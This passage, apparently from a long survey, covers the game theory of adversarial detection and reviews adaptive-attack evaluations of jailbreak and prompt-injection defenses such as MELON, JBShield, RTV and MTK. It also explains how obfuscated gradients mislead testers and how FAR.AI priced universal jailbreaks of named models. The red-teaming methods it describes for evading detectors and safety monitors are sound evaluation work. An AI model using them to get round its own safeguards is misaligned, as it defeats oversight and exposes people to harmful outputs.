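*q* = (*R* − *G*) / (*R* + *L*)

where the attacker gains *R* if undetected and loses *L* if detected. If the result is negative, the defender doesn't need to flag the attack at all. With *R* = 10, *L* = 8 and *G* = 4, this gives the one-third rate for an attack that earns nothing when caught. If some attackers use throwaway accounts and have nothing to lose, holding them to 4 takes a rate of 60%. A defender who can't tell the two types apart has to use the higher rate for everyone, or let the attackers with throwaway accounts earn more.

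Roussillon and Loiseau showed that the defender can find the best policy by choosing one number *G* for each type, however many features the classifier uses. Loosening the limit on a rare type does the defender little harm and may prevent many false alarms. Their method learns these numbers from labeled examples, so the defender doesn't have to know in advance how honest people behave or how common each type is.

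An illustration of the method used 284,807 real card payments, 0.172% of them fraudulent, but replaced the recorded frauds with an imaginary fraudster who chooses the amount, keeps it if undetected and loses nothing if caught. The best policy flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time when a false alarm cost the bank 0.6% of the payment, and about 10% of the time when it cost 7.4%. By the formula, the fraudster could earn an average of about €70 per attempt under the strict policy and €630 under the lenient one. A roughly twelvefold increase in the cost of a false alarm therefore made fraud about nine times as profitable.

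### Switching between two classifiers

Randomizing over thresholds can deter attackers because each attack risks a penalty. Some designers instead switch at random between different classifiers, so an attacker can't be sure which one to evade. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) asked how often a defender with two classifiers should use each one.

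If a defender has two classifiers and the attacker tailors one input to get past one of them, the defender should use each half the time, even if one is more accurate. Otherwise, the attacker would target whichever classifier the defender used more. If the attacker makes broad changes that affect many inputs at once, the defender should usually stay with the more accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li suggest that ordinary spam is closer to the broad attack, and e-mail fraud aimed at one person is closer to the tailored one.

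Switching adds little protection when both classifiers are good. In the model, a tailored attack succeeds with probability

1 − *D*/2

where *D* is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Two classifiers with error rates of 3% and 5% can disagree on at most 8% of inputs, so the attack still succeeds at least 96% of the time. In experiments with spam filters, switching made it harder for an attacker to copy the defender's rule, but this advantage faded as the defender trained the filters on more data and they became more alike.

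The formula also suggests that worse classifiers would be safer, since they disagree more. Vorobeychik and Li reject that as practical advice. In their model, a tailored attack always beats the classifier it targets, so the defender can stop it only if they happen to be using the other one. An attacker who loses nothing by failing could also try again.

### When defending costs more than it saves

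Sometimes the best choice is to use no special defense. Samsinger and colleagues studied image classifiers trained to resist slightly altered images. This training lowers their accuracy on ordinary images, in one published example from 95.2% to 87.3%. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what share of the images comes from attackers.

Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 95% of normal images and 5% of attacked ones right, while a hardened classifier gets 87% and 45% right. (These are invented round numbers.) Hardening loses 8 points on normal images and gains 40 on attacked ones. The two classifiers do equally well when the attacked share is

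loss on normal images / (loss on normal images + gain on attacked images) = 8 / (8 + 40) ≈ 17%

When attackers alter less than a certain share of images, the ordinary classifier makes fewer mistakes than the defended one. Using published results for two real defenses, Samsinger and colleagues found that this break-even share was about 17% for the first and 10% for the second. Of the second defense's several versions, one was best when attackers altered between 10% and 30% of images, another was best above 30%, and two more were never best.

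The rule gives every mistake equal weight. On that assumption, most defenses seem not to be worth using, because few systems receive close to 10% attacked inputs. But if a missed attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the gain on attacked images counts 100 times as much, and the break-even share in the invented example falls from 17% to 0.2%. A photo-sorting service might reasonably skip the hardened classifier, while a system that screens requests for help with weapons could need it even if attacks are very rare.

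Samsinger and colleagues also conclude that a rational attacker who loses almost nothing when an attempt fails will attack as much as possible. The defender should then choose how strict to be based on how many inputs attackers could alter, since the number they alter today may be much lower.

### When the assumptions are wrong

A small error in a payoff can reverse the result. Suppose the defender in the two-attack game believes the penalty is 8 and flags 76% of strong attacks, but the real penalty is 7. The strong attack then has a payoff of about 4.7, so every attacker uses it, and the defender's total cost is 224 instead of 104. Flagging all strong-looking visits would have led to a total cost of 112 and deterred the strong attack for any penalty above 6. When the penalty is uncertain, a designer may do better to accept some extra false alarms than to set the flagging rate just above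 the calculated minimum.

Penalties and rewards also change over time. If the penalty is the loss of an account, it shrinks as accounts get cheaper, and once it falls below 6, no flagging rate deters the strong attack. Dritsoula and colleagues used the same penalty for every attack, which suits a ban but not a fine that grows with the amount stolen. If attackers find a way to earn 6 from the mild attack, the defender needs to flag only half of strong attacks to deter them, but each mild attack now does more harm.

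The defender may also have a signal that attackers don't know about. In one experiment, Dritsoula and colleagues gave the defender a second measurement of each visitor's behavior. The defender did much better while attackers were unaware of it, but lost most of the improvement once attackers found out and adjusted. A designer who evaluates a new signal before attackers know about it will therefore overestimate its lasting value.

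Some attackers don't calculate and run the same script whatever happens. Dritsoula and colleagues note that the equilibrium policy still limits the defender's loss, because it has the best worst case. They add that a defender could first identify attackers with a predictable pattern and deal with them separately. However, each penalty on the attacker counts as a gain for the defender in that loss calculation. Someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't care about being banned will use the strong attack every time, doing harm of 10. Banning that person may prevent nothing if they never planned a second attack.

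### Games between attackers and language models

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a jailbreak attempt as a conversation in which the defender chooses each reply knowing that the attacker will see it before choosing the next message. A reply that looks safe can therefore be a poor choice. For example, if a model declines a request but offers a related tip, the tip may help the attacker choose the next question.

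One defense simulates an attacker's possible next moves and blocks messages that closely resemble known or simulated jailbreaks. The aim is a local equilibrium, in which an attacker can't succeed by slightly changing a blocked message. The tests used an automated attacker that used feedback from earlier attempts, with 100 rounds per run and five runs per model.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks per run, no defense | With the defense | Reduction |
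|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.8 | 27.2 | 20% |

With 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, the defense cut successful jailbreaks from 79.0 to 39.4, but that reduction would make little difference to an attacker who needs only one success.

A designer can't use the game to decide how strict to be, because only a successful jailbreak changes anyone's score. The attacker loses no points for being blocked, and the defender loses none for blocking an honest user, so a model that refused every request would be a perfect defender. Han and Zhu take the small number of blocks as a sign that the defense does not interfere with ordinary use, but they counted blocks during attacks and did not test the defense on honest requests.

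Other researchers use games to train models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes training an attacker and a defender against each other. It proves that if a plain refusal scores zero, the defender answers every request safely at equilibrium, but it acknowledges that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. *MAGIC* (2026) argues that this proof covers only the average answer, so a model could still give some harmful ones. In its version, the defender moves after seeing the attacker's request, and the theorem covers every answer the model might give at equilibrium.

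The experimental evidence is more limited. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacker trained this way succeeded on nearly 56% of harmful requests against Qwen2.5-7B, with ten tries at each. The defender trained alongside this attacker resisted it relatively well, which the paper describes as expected. That result is weak evidence that the defender would resist attackers who use other methods.

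*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) adds harmless decoy answers, like ProAct's, to such a game. The decoys mislead the attacker about where the weak points are. In the model, which assumes that the decoys work, the attacker's gain disappears as the defender becomes more capable.

### Honest people respond too

In most of these models, honest users behave the same way whatever the defender does. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies people who change their behavior to get a better decision, such as applicants for a loan or a college place. The decision-maker commits to a rule, and each person then changes whatever is worth changing. This is a Stackelberg game like the one between a defender and an attacker, except that many of the people responding deserve to be accepted.

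A decision-maker can guard against gaming by raising the cutoff. Suppose a lender wants to accept people with a true score of at least 600, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points with effort that doesn't make them more likely to repay. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, people with true scores from 590 to 599 can get a loan. A cutoff of 610 prevents this, but everyone with a true score from 600 to 609 then has to make the same effort to get a loan they already deserved.

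Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified people the social burden. They proved, under fairly general conditions, that this burden rises or stays the same when a decision-maker becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming. The burden is also greater for qualified members of a group that starts with lower scores or finds it harder to raise them. They illustrated this with American credit scores.

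Security systems can place a similar burden on honest users. A virologist whose questions keep setting off a classifier may spend an hour proving where she works, reword every question, or give up and use another service. In each case, the measured false positive rate goes down, so a designer who looks only at that rate will underestimate how much the strict setting burdens honest users.

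## Testing the defense against an attacker who knows how it works

A strict setting is worth its burden on honest users only if the defense makes attackers give something up. The designer's estimates can't establish this, because they cover only attacks the designer has thought of. A better test is to let skilled people attack the defense with full knowledge of how it works, then measure how much they have to give up.

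### The test, in order

The test starts with a threat model, because readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing what the attacker could see and do. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a designer might reveal or hide: the model's structure and weights, its training method and data, the random choices it makes while running, and what a query returns. They believe a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the structure, the training method and the ability to send queries. They also want claims that others could refute, such as 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than a stated amount. A claim about an imposed tradeoff has to cover both of the attacker's goals, for example that no attack that gets through more than half the time keeps more than 20% of its value.

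The threat model should not limit how much computation the attacker can use. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Testers can still evaluate defenses meant to make attacks require more computation, by using as much as they need and reporting the amount as a result. A test with a limit shows only what attacks within that limit can do.

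Testers also need the defense's full design. Without it, they partly measure how hard the design is to guess. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much knowing the design helps against MELON, a defense against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail. MELON runs the agent a second time with a substitute request and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any of its actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with its full design.

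Testers should then try to evade the detector and get a useful answer in the same attack. Suppose half of all attempts evade the detector and half get a useful answer. The share that do both could be anything from zero to 50%, and a defense that imposes a tradeoff is meant to keep it near zero. Nasr and colleagues measured both for Data Sentinel, which checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. Their attack evaded the check every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense, so the attacker gave up almost nothing by evading the check. The researchers also checked every successful attack by hand, because the programs that usually score attacks can make mistakes or be fooled.

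The report should give the best attack's result on each input, not the average across attacks. If three attacks each work on a different third of the inputs, the average success rate is 33%, but an attacker who tries all three always succeeds. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it. When failed attempts can lead to a ban, the report should also say how many attempts the attacker needed. The best attack may come from people rather than an automated search. On a selection of defenses and tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 people in their public competition together succeeded every time.

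The designer has to repeat the test whenever the defense changes or attack tools improve. Fixing a weakness that testers found creates a new, untested defense. Nasr and colleagues considered automated attacks on language models less reliable than those on image classifiers, so a defense that survived the automated tools of 2025 may not survive better ones.

### Image defenses that only hid the way

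An attacker's program usually follows the gradient to find changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that would increase the classifier's error. The program takes many small steps in that direction while keeping the total change too small for people to notice. A good defense would force the attacker to choose between fooling the classifier and leaving the image looking the same.

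Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose designers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the team named obfuscated gradients, which left attackers' programs with a missing, wrong or useless gradient. Some defenses included a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others changed the image or the classifier at random, so a gradient measured once was misleading the next time. A few chained together so many computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

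Images that fooled these classifiers still existed, and attackers only needed another way to find them. The team found ways to approximate the missing information and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. These are four of them, with accuracy on attacked images:

| Defense | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy in the later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming the image, for instance by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
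| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image closer to typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which represents pixel values in coarse steps, plus training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |

The last defense combined a new encoding with an older method, training on attacked images. The older method alone gave 47% accuracy at the same limit on changes. The encoding had seemed to add more than 30 points to that, but it made the classifier easier to attack.

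In each case, the designers tested an attack whose results fell well below the tradeoff curve and mistook those results for the curve. The trapdoor defense that Carlini broke in 2020 had a similar weakness, since it led attack programs away from flaws without removing them.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Seven years later, Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Designers were testing them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defense. For most of the twelve defenses the team chose, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

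The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted known kinds of attack to each defense and ran them with plenty of computing time.

| Type of defense | Defenses | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
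| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case, and 95% |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign trained the model to resist attacks like those it had seen, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time.

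The table can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team tested them on different tasks. Some of the simulated attackers also had more help than a real one might get. Those attacking the separate detectors, for example, could see the detector's confidence score for each verdict. The success rates also leave out the failed attempts that a monitored service would have detected. A rate above 90% shows that working attacks exist and that a determined searcher can find them, but not that someone who loses an account after every few flags could complete the search. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

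### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield looks for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. It measures one signal associated with harmful requests and another associated with jailbreaks, and it flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its designers reported that attacks adapted to it never succeeded against Llama 3 8B. However, *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that the designers did not describe their adaptive attack in detail or publish its code.

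Derya and Sunar wrote their own attacks and tried each on 100 harmful requests. An attack did not always produce a prompt worth testing. The counts below follow from the published percentages for the best version of each attack:

| What the attack aimed for | Prompts produced | Evaded JBShield | Evaded it and got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an answer | 98 | 7 | 6 |
| Evading the detector | 94 | 94 | 47 |
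| Both | 88 | 88 | 47 |

The paper reports a success rate of 53.4% for the combined attack and 50% for the one that aimed only at evasion. Those rates are shares of the prompts each attack produced. Each attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, so aiming for both goals made little difference here. Measuring both goals mattered a great deal, because a tester who counted only evasion would have credited the evasion-only attack with 94 successes, half of which were worthless to the attacker.

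When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with more or fewer examples, the combined attack still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the failure. The jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold in every prompt the combined attack produced, but that didn't trigger JBShield because the other signal was low. In the tests, lowering one signal tended to raise the other. Attackers therefore faced a tradeoff, but they could escape it because JBShield required both signals to be high.

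Their replacement, called RTV, measures how strongly a prompt activates the model's tendency to refuse. It does this at three layers of the model and for the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives a list *f* of 15 numbers. RTV then calculates how unusual the list is:

*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average list for a group of ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers vary and move together within the group. A deviation counts for more if prompts in the group rarely deviate that way. RTV calculates a prompt's distance *d* from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of openly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. The model should refuse openly harmful prompts without RTV's help.

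RTV caught all 164 of the attack prompts Derya and Sunar made against JBShield, at a setting meant to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary prompts. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps per request as the attack on JBShield. Successes were also much rarer, so each one took far more than 13 times as much computing. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a tradeoff the defense imposes, in which the attacker has to suppress the model's refusal to get an answer, but doing so disturbs the pattern that RTV checks.

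However, 7% may not be the figure to plan for. PAIR, the request-rewriting attack, had no knowledge of RTV, yet RTV caught only 58% of its prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. On another existing attack, RTV caught 72% and JBShield 97%. Derya and Sunar give only detection rates for these attacks, so the missed prompts may not have gotten harmful answers. PAIR also had one of the largest jailbreak taxes in Nikolić and colleagues' tests, so any answers could have been poor. A designer would need to measure the quality of those answers before relying on it being low.

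The adaptive attack also stopped after 600 steps per request, and most searches used most of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned against limits below several thousand steps. The successful searches took only 181 steps on average, so a longer search might not add many successes, but nobody has run one. All the tests used a single model.

### A detector that follows prompts through the model

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) broke four other detectors of this kind before proposing their own, MTK. The older detectors rely on a fixed measurement, such as the model's activity at one layer, to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. An attacker who knows the measurement can look for a jailbreak with a reading typical of harmless prompts.

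MTK instead follows a prompt through all the layers. At each layer, it ranks 1,600 reference prompts by how close they are to the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak tends to start near the harmful ones and move away. MTK flags prompts whose sequence of ranks is unusual.

These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with each detector set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts wrongly:

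| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Adaptive attacks caught | Estimated share of adaptive attacks that worked and evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

On a second model, Vicuna 7B, the four older detectors caught none of the adaptive attacks. On average, 88% of the attacks both worked and evaded detection by these detectors, compared with 13% for MTK.

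Zhang and colleagues calculated the last column by multiplying two rates. Against MTK, 72% of the attacks jailbroke the model and 24% went undetected, and 0.72 × 0.24 ≈ 17%. This assumes that evading MTK doesn't change a jailbreak's chance of working. The true share could be anywhere from zero, if no undetected prompt worked, to 24%, if all of them did. To tell whether MTK imposes a tradeoff, they would have to count the prompts that both jailbroke the model and went undetected.

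Some of their other results do suggest a tradeoff. They tried three attacks on MTK, each with nine different weights on evasion. In one attack, raising that weight from its lowest to its highest value cut MTK's detection rate from 80% to 29%, but it also cut the share of working jailbreaks from 62% to 21%. In another, more weight on evasion raised the detection rate from 75% to 100%. An attack that is detected more often when it puts more weight on evasion is probably a poor attack, so its failure is weak evidence that MTK is robust. The paper reports that an average of 7% of attacks across all these settings both worked and evaded detection, but the attacker's best setting reached 19%.

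Zhang and colleagues partly credit MTK's robustness to the fact that ranks change in jumps and have no gradient. Attackers therefore have to target an approximation of what MTK measures. Athalye and colleagues found that missing gradients had made several weak defenses look strong, so MTK's lack of a gradient is a reason to test it further. The three attacks used approximations, but MTK's own designers wrote those attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts at every layer.

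A 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts may also be too high for a busy service. When Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 0.1%, MTK caught 19% of ordinary attacks.

### Does secrecy count?

The studies that test with full disclosure all follow Kerckhoffs's principle. Some researchers object that real attackers rarely know so much, and that keeping them ignorant can be a useful part of a defense.

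The strongest argument for counting only the protection that survives disclosure is that a secret can fail all at once, without the defender noticing. Until then, the defender can't tell whether attacks are failing because the defense is good or because attackers haven't yet understood it. Secrecy also keeps away people who would report flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this effect as a game. People search for flaws in either open systems, which are free to examine, or closed ones, which are not. Some report what they find, and others exploit it. A searcher's chance of finding a flaw first is their skill weight divided by the total skill weight of everyone searching the same system.

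As an invented example, suppose a flaw is worth 100 to a criminal and 10 to an honest researcher, and examining the closed system costs 20. No honest researcher will examine the closed system, so only criminals find its flaws. In the full model, rewards vary from person to person, and some honest researchers examine closed systems. Park and Park proved that with enough searchers, criminals are still more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one.

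The proof requires that criminals tend to gain more from a flaw and that at least some honest researchers can examine open systems for free. It also leaves out what happens after somebody finds a flaw. This matters for classifiers and language models because a developer who learns of a jailbreak may not be able to fix the underlying weakness, and an honest researcher benefits less from finding a flaw first if nobody can fix it.

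Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, takes the other side, arguing that it is inconsistent for cryptographers to assume that attackers have limited computing power but will find any practical attack that exists. He argues that attackers' ingenuity is limited too, and that a system could be secure because an attack on it is hard to invent. He proposes measuring that difficulty by how long the shortest program that turns the system's code into the attack's code would take to run. He sketches the idea but does not build a system that relies on it for security.

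Pavlovic defends secrecy more narrowly than the title suggests, because he assumes that the attacker can read the system's code. He concedes that reverse engineering, or working out a design from the finished product, usually succeeds. His example is the DVD, which carries a hidden key to its own copy protection. This stopped most users until somebody worked out the system. He describes this kind of security as a continuing process in which the defender has to restore the obscurity each time it wears out.

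In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. They also looked for documented attacks on real machine-learning systems and found that researchers had carried out many of them, often without a plausible criminal motive. Like Samsinger and colleagues, they calculate when a hardened model is worth its lower accuracy. If 1% of inputs are attacks and all mistakes are equally harmful, hardening a model that is 95% accurate is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than about one percentage point. This calculation ignores the cost of the additional training.

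Raff and colleagues recommend alternatives to hardening the model, such as requiring a credit card at sign-up, retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of its decisions by hand. They make exceptions for companies whose data or models have already been stolen, and for products that attackers can take apart at home.

Most of these measures would pass a test with full disclosure. An attacker who knows about the credit card requirement still needs a card, and one who knows that the model will change next month still has to start again. The two sides therefore disagree about less than they seem to. Only the difference between 33% and 100% depends on the attacker's ignorance.

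A designer can measure how much a defense relies on secrecy by testing it against both informed and uninformed attackers. For MELON, their success rates differed by only 19 points, and uninformed attackers already succeeded three times out of four. In the research that Raff and colleagues cite, the difference was at least 67 points, large enough for secrecy to help until attackers learn the design. A designer also needs to know how long that takes, which none of these studies measured. The time may be getting shorter, because Park and Park note that AI tools have made the search for flaws faster and opened it to more people, while developers struggle to keep up with repairs.

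A company can tell testers everything about the defense without publishing the details, so wanting secrecy is no reason to keep the design from them. Their tests can show how well the defense works once attackers know the design. The company should treat any additional protection from secrecy as temporary.

### Signs that a defense relies on obscurity

Some of these signs appear in the designer's own results, before any outsider has tested the defense.

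| Sign | Reported case |
|---|---|
| An attack without access to the defense does better than one with full access | Images made to fool a different model cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' attack with full access cut it only to 80%. |
| The designers tried only a very simple search | The designers of stochastic activation pruning, which switches off parts of a classifier at random, tested a single-step attack. A longer search cut accuracy to 0%. |
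| The designers dismissed a stronger attack as infeasible | The designers of random resizing called one "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. |
| Attackers do better once they learn the design | Success against MELON rose from 76% to 95%. |
| Outsiders can't repeat the adaptive test | JBShield's designers reported 0% success without publishing their attack. A later attack reached 53.4%. |
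| The secret comes with the product | Researchers extracted a list of trusted text from the antivirus program Cylance and used it to make malware look harmless. |
| Trying harder to evade doesn't help the attacker | In one attack on MTK, more weight on evasion raised detection from 75% to 100%. Nobody has yet published a stronger attack on it. |

Athalye and colleagues warn that signs like these may not reveal every case. Checking for them can also remove suspicion about a defense. The designers who trained classifiers on attacked images had run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list, and their defense was one of only two among the nine whose claims held up.

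## Putting a price on breaking the defense

A good adaptive test can show that an attack works, but its success rate doesn't measure how much effort the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A tester who allows ten attempts records a 100% success rate for both, although the second took ten times as much effort. Cryptographers instead judge a system by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it.

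Testers of language models measure effort in several units:

| Unit | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Estimating how often an attacker risks a flag or a ban | Treats a cheap query and an expensive one alike |
| Computation | Comparing attacks that work in very different ways | Leaves out human skill |
| Expert hours | Measuring the skill and persistence an attack takes | Depends on who the experts are |
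| Dollars | Comparing the effort with the attacker's gain | Depends on which expenses the tester counts |

An average in any of these units can hide large differences between attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. About one attempt in 36 succeeded, but all the successes came from 1,179 people, roughly a quarter of the participants, who averaged 133 breaks each.

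### A dollar price for a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which gives dollar prices for breaking four leading models. The team started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code and online forums, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

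The researchers tested each combination on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, they first tried eight requests per domain and dropped the combination from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. Where it passed, they tried 24 new requests with the same threshold and, if it passed again, the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

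| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,200, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that were universal from about 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5, and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a check against human judgments, the automated scoring missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes, so the true prices for the two weaker models may be lower.

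The average price of a Grok 4.5 jailbreak that works in at least one domain is $58. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that this amount was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The full results don't support that claim, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### How the estimate works

The average cost is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, however, and ten jailbreaks that are minor variations on a single idea are harder to come across than ten unrelated ones. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find the first:

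cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

Each candidate is one combination of techniques. The attacker tries it on eight requests and, if at least four succeed, continues to 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a query costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first screen, one candidate in 50 is universal, and there are no near-duplicates. The attacker averages 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 queries per candidate, so finding a universal jailbreak costs about $64. Without the screen, it would cost $515. The published estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by a similar factor. The median across domains is $393 with the screen and about $3,300 without it.

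The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. According to the announcement, Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break in cyber, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. In the appendix, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where random search succeeded, at $206, and chemistry is the cheapest, at $102. Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro by either method, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single dollar figure.

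### What finding nothing proves

The $14,200 for the two stronger models comes from a standard statistical argument. Suppose a random candidate has a chance *r* of being universal. The chance that *n* candidates all fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is large, a long run of failures is unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

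After 1,000 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of candidates are universal. At that rate, a random search would test at least 333 candidates on average before finding a universal one. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each candidate gives a lower bound on the search's average cost.

The bound depends on how long the testers searched as well as on how good the defense is. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random combinations without success, the same calculation would have given about $142,000, even though neither model had changed. The appendix also gives the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search found nothing either, so the figure can't show which of the four models is best protected there.

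The estimated cost is a lower bound on what an attacker would spend on average, although the appendix describes it as the least an attacker will have to spend. If 0.3% of candidates were universal, an attacker who tried 33 of them would have about a 10% chance of finding one, at a tenth of that cost.

Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs under other assumptions. With different screens, the bound stayed between $12,500 and $14,200. The standard of proof matters more, because confirming a candidate can take from 21 to 441 queries instead of 103, depending on how small a difference the attacker wants to detect. The cost changes roughly in proportion, which would put the bound somewhere between $3,000 and $60,000. The order of the models stayed the same throughout.

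An earlier incident with Claude Fable 5 gives good reason not to read "none found" as "none exists". Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a cybersecurity jailbreak, since addressed, prompted the restriction. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, after it had returned to general use.

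### Results for newer models

FAR.AI does not seem to have published prices for the models that came out in the autumn of 2026. The nearest substitute is Gray Swan's estimate of the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 71 and 34 |
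| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 18 and 16 |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if every attempt had the same chance of success. They suggest that OpenAI's model is still harder to break than Google's, though by a factor of two to four. They can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because getting one success on one request is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of requests. For xAI's models there is only an undated ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which puts Grok 4.7 third among the models it compares. If the ranking reflects better safeguards, the $58 price for breaking Grok 4.5 may already be out of date.

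### Costs that an attacker can avoid

FAR.AI's prices include only the fees for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Building the tools would add to the cost. In other ways, the prices may be far too high.

The team left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's answers, reasoning that such searches would cost too much to run across thousands of combinations. But it noted that they can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said explicitly that this was not the hardest possible test. The $14,200 figure therefore bounds the cost of fixed attacks, which a serious attacker might not choose for those models.

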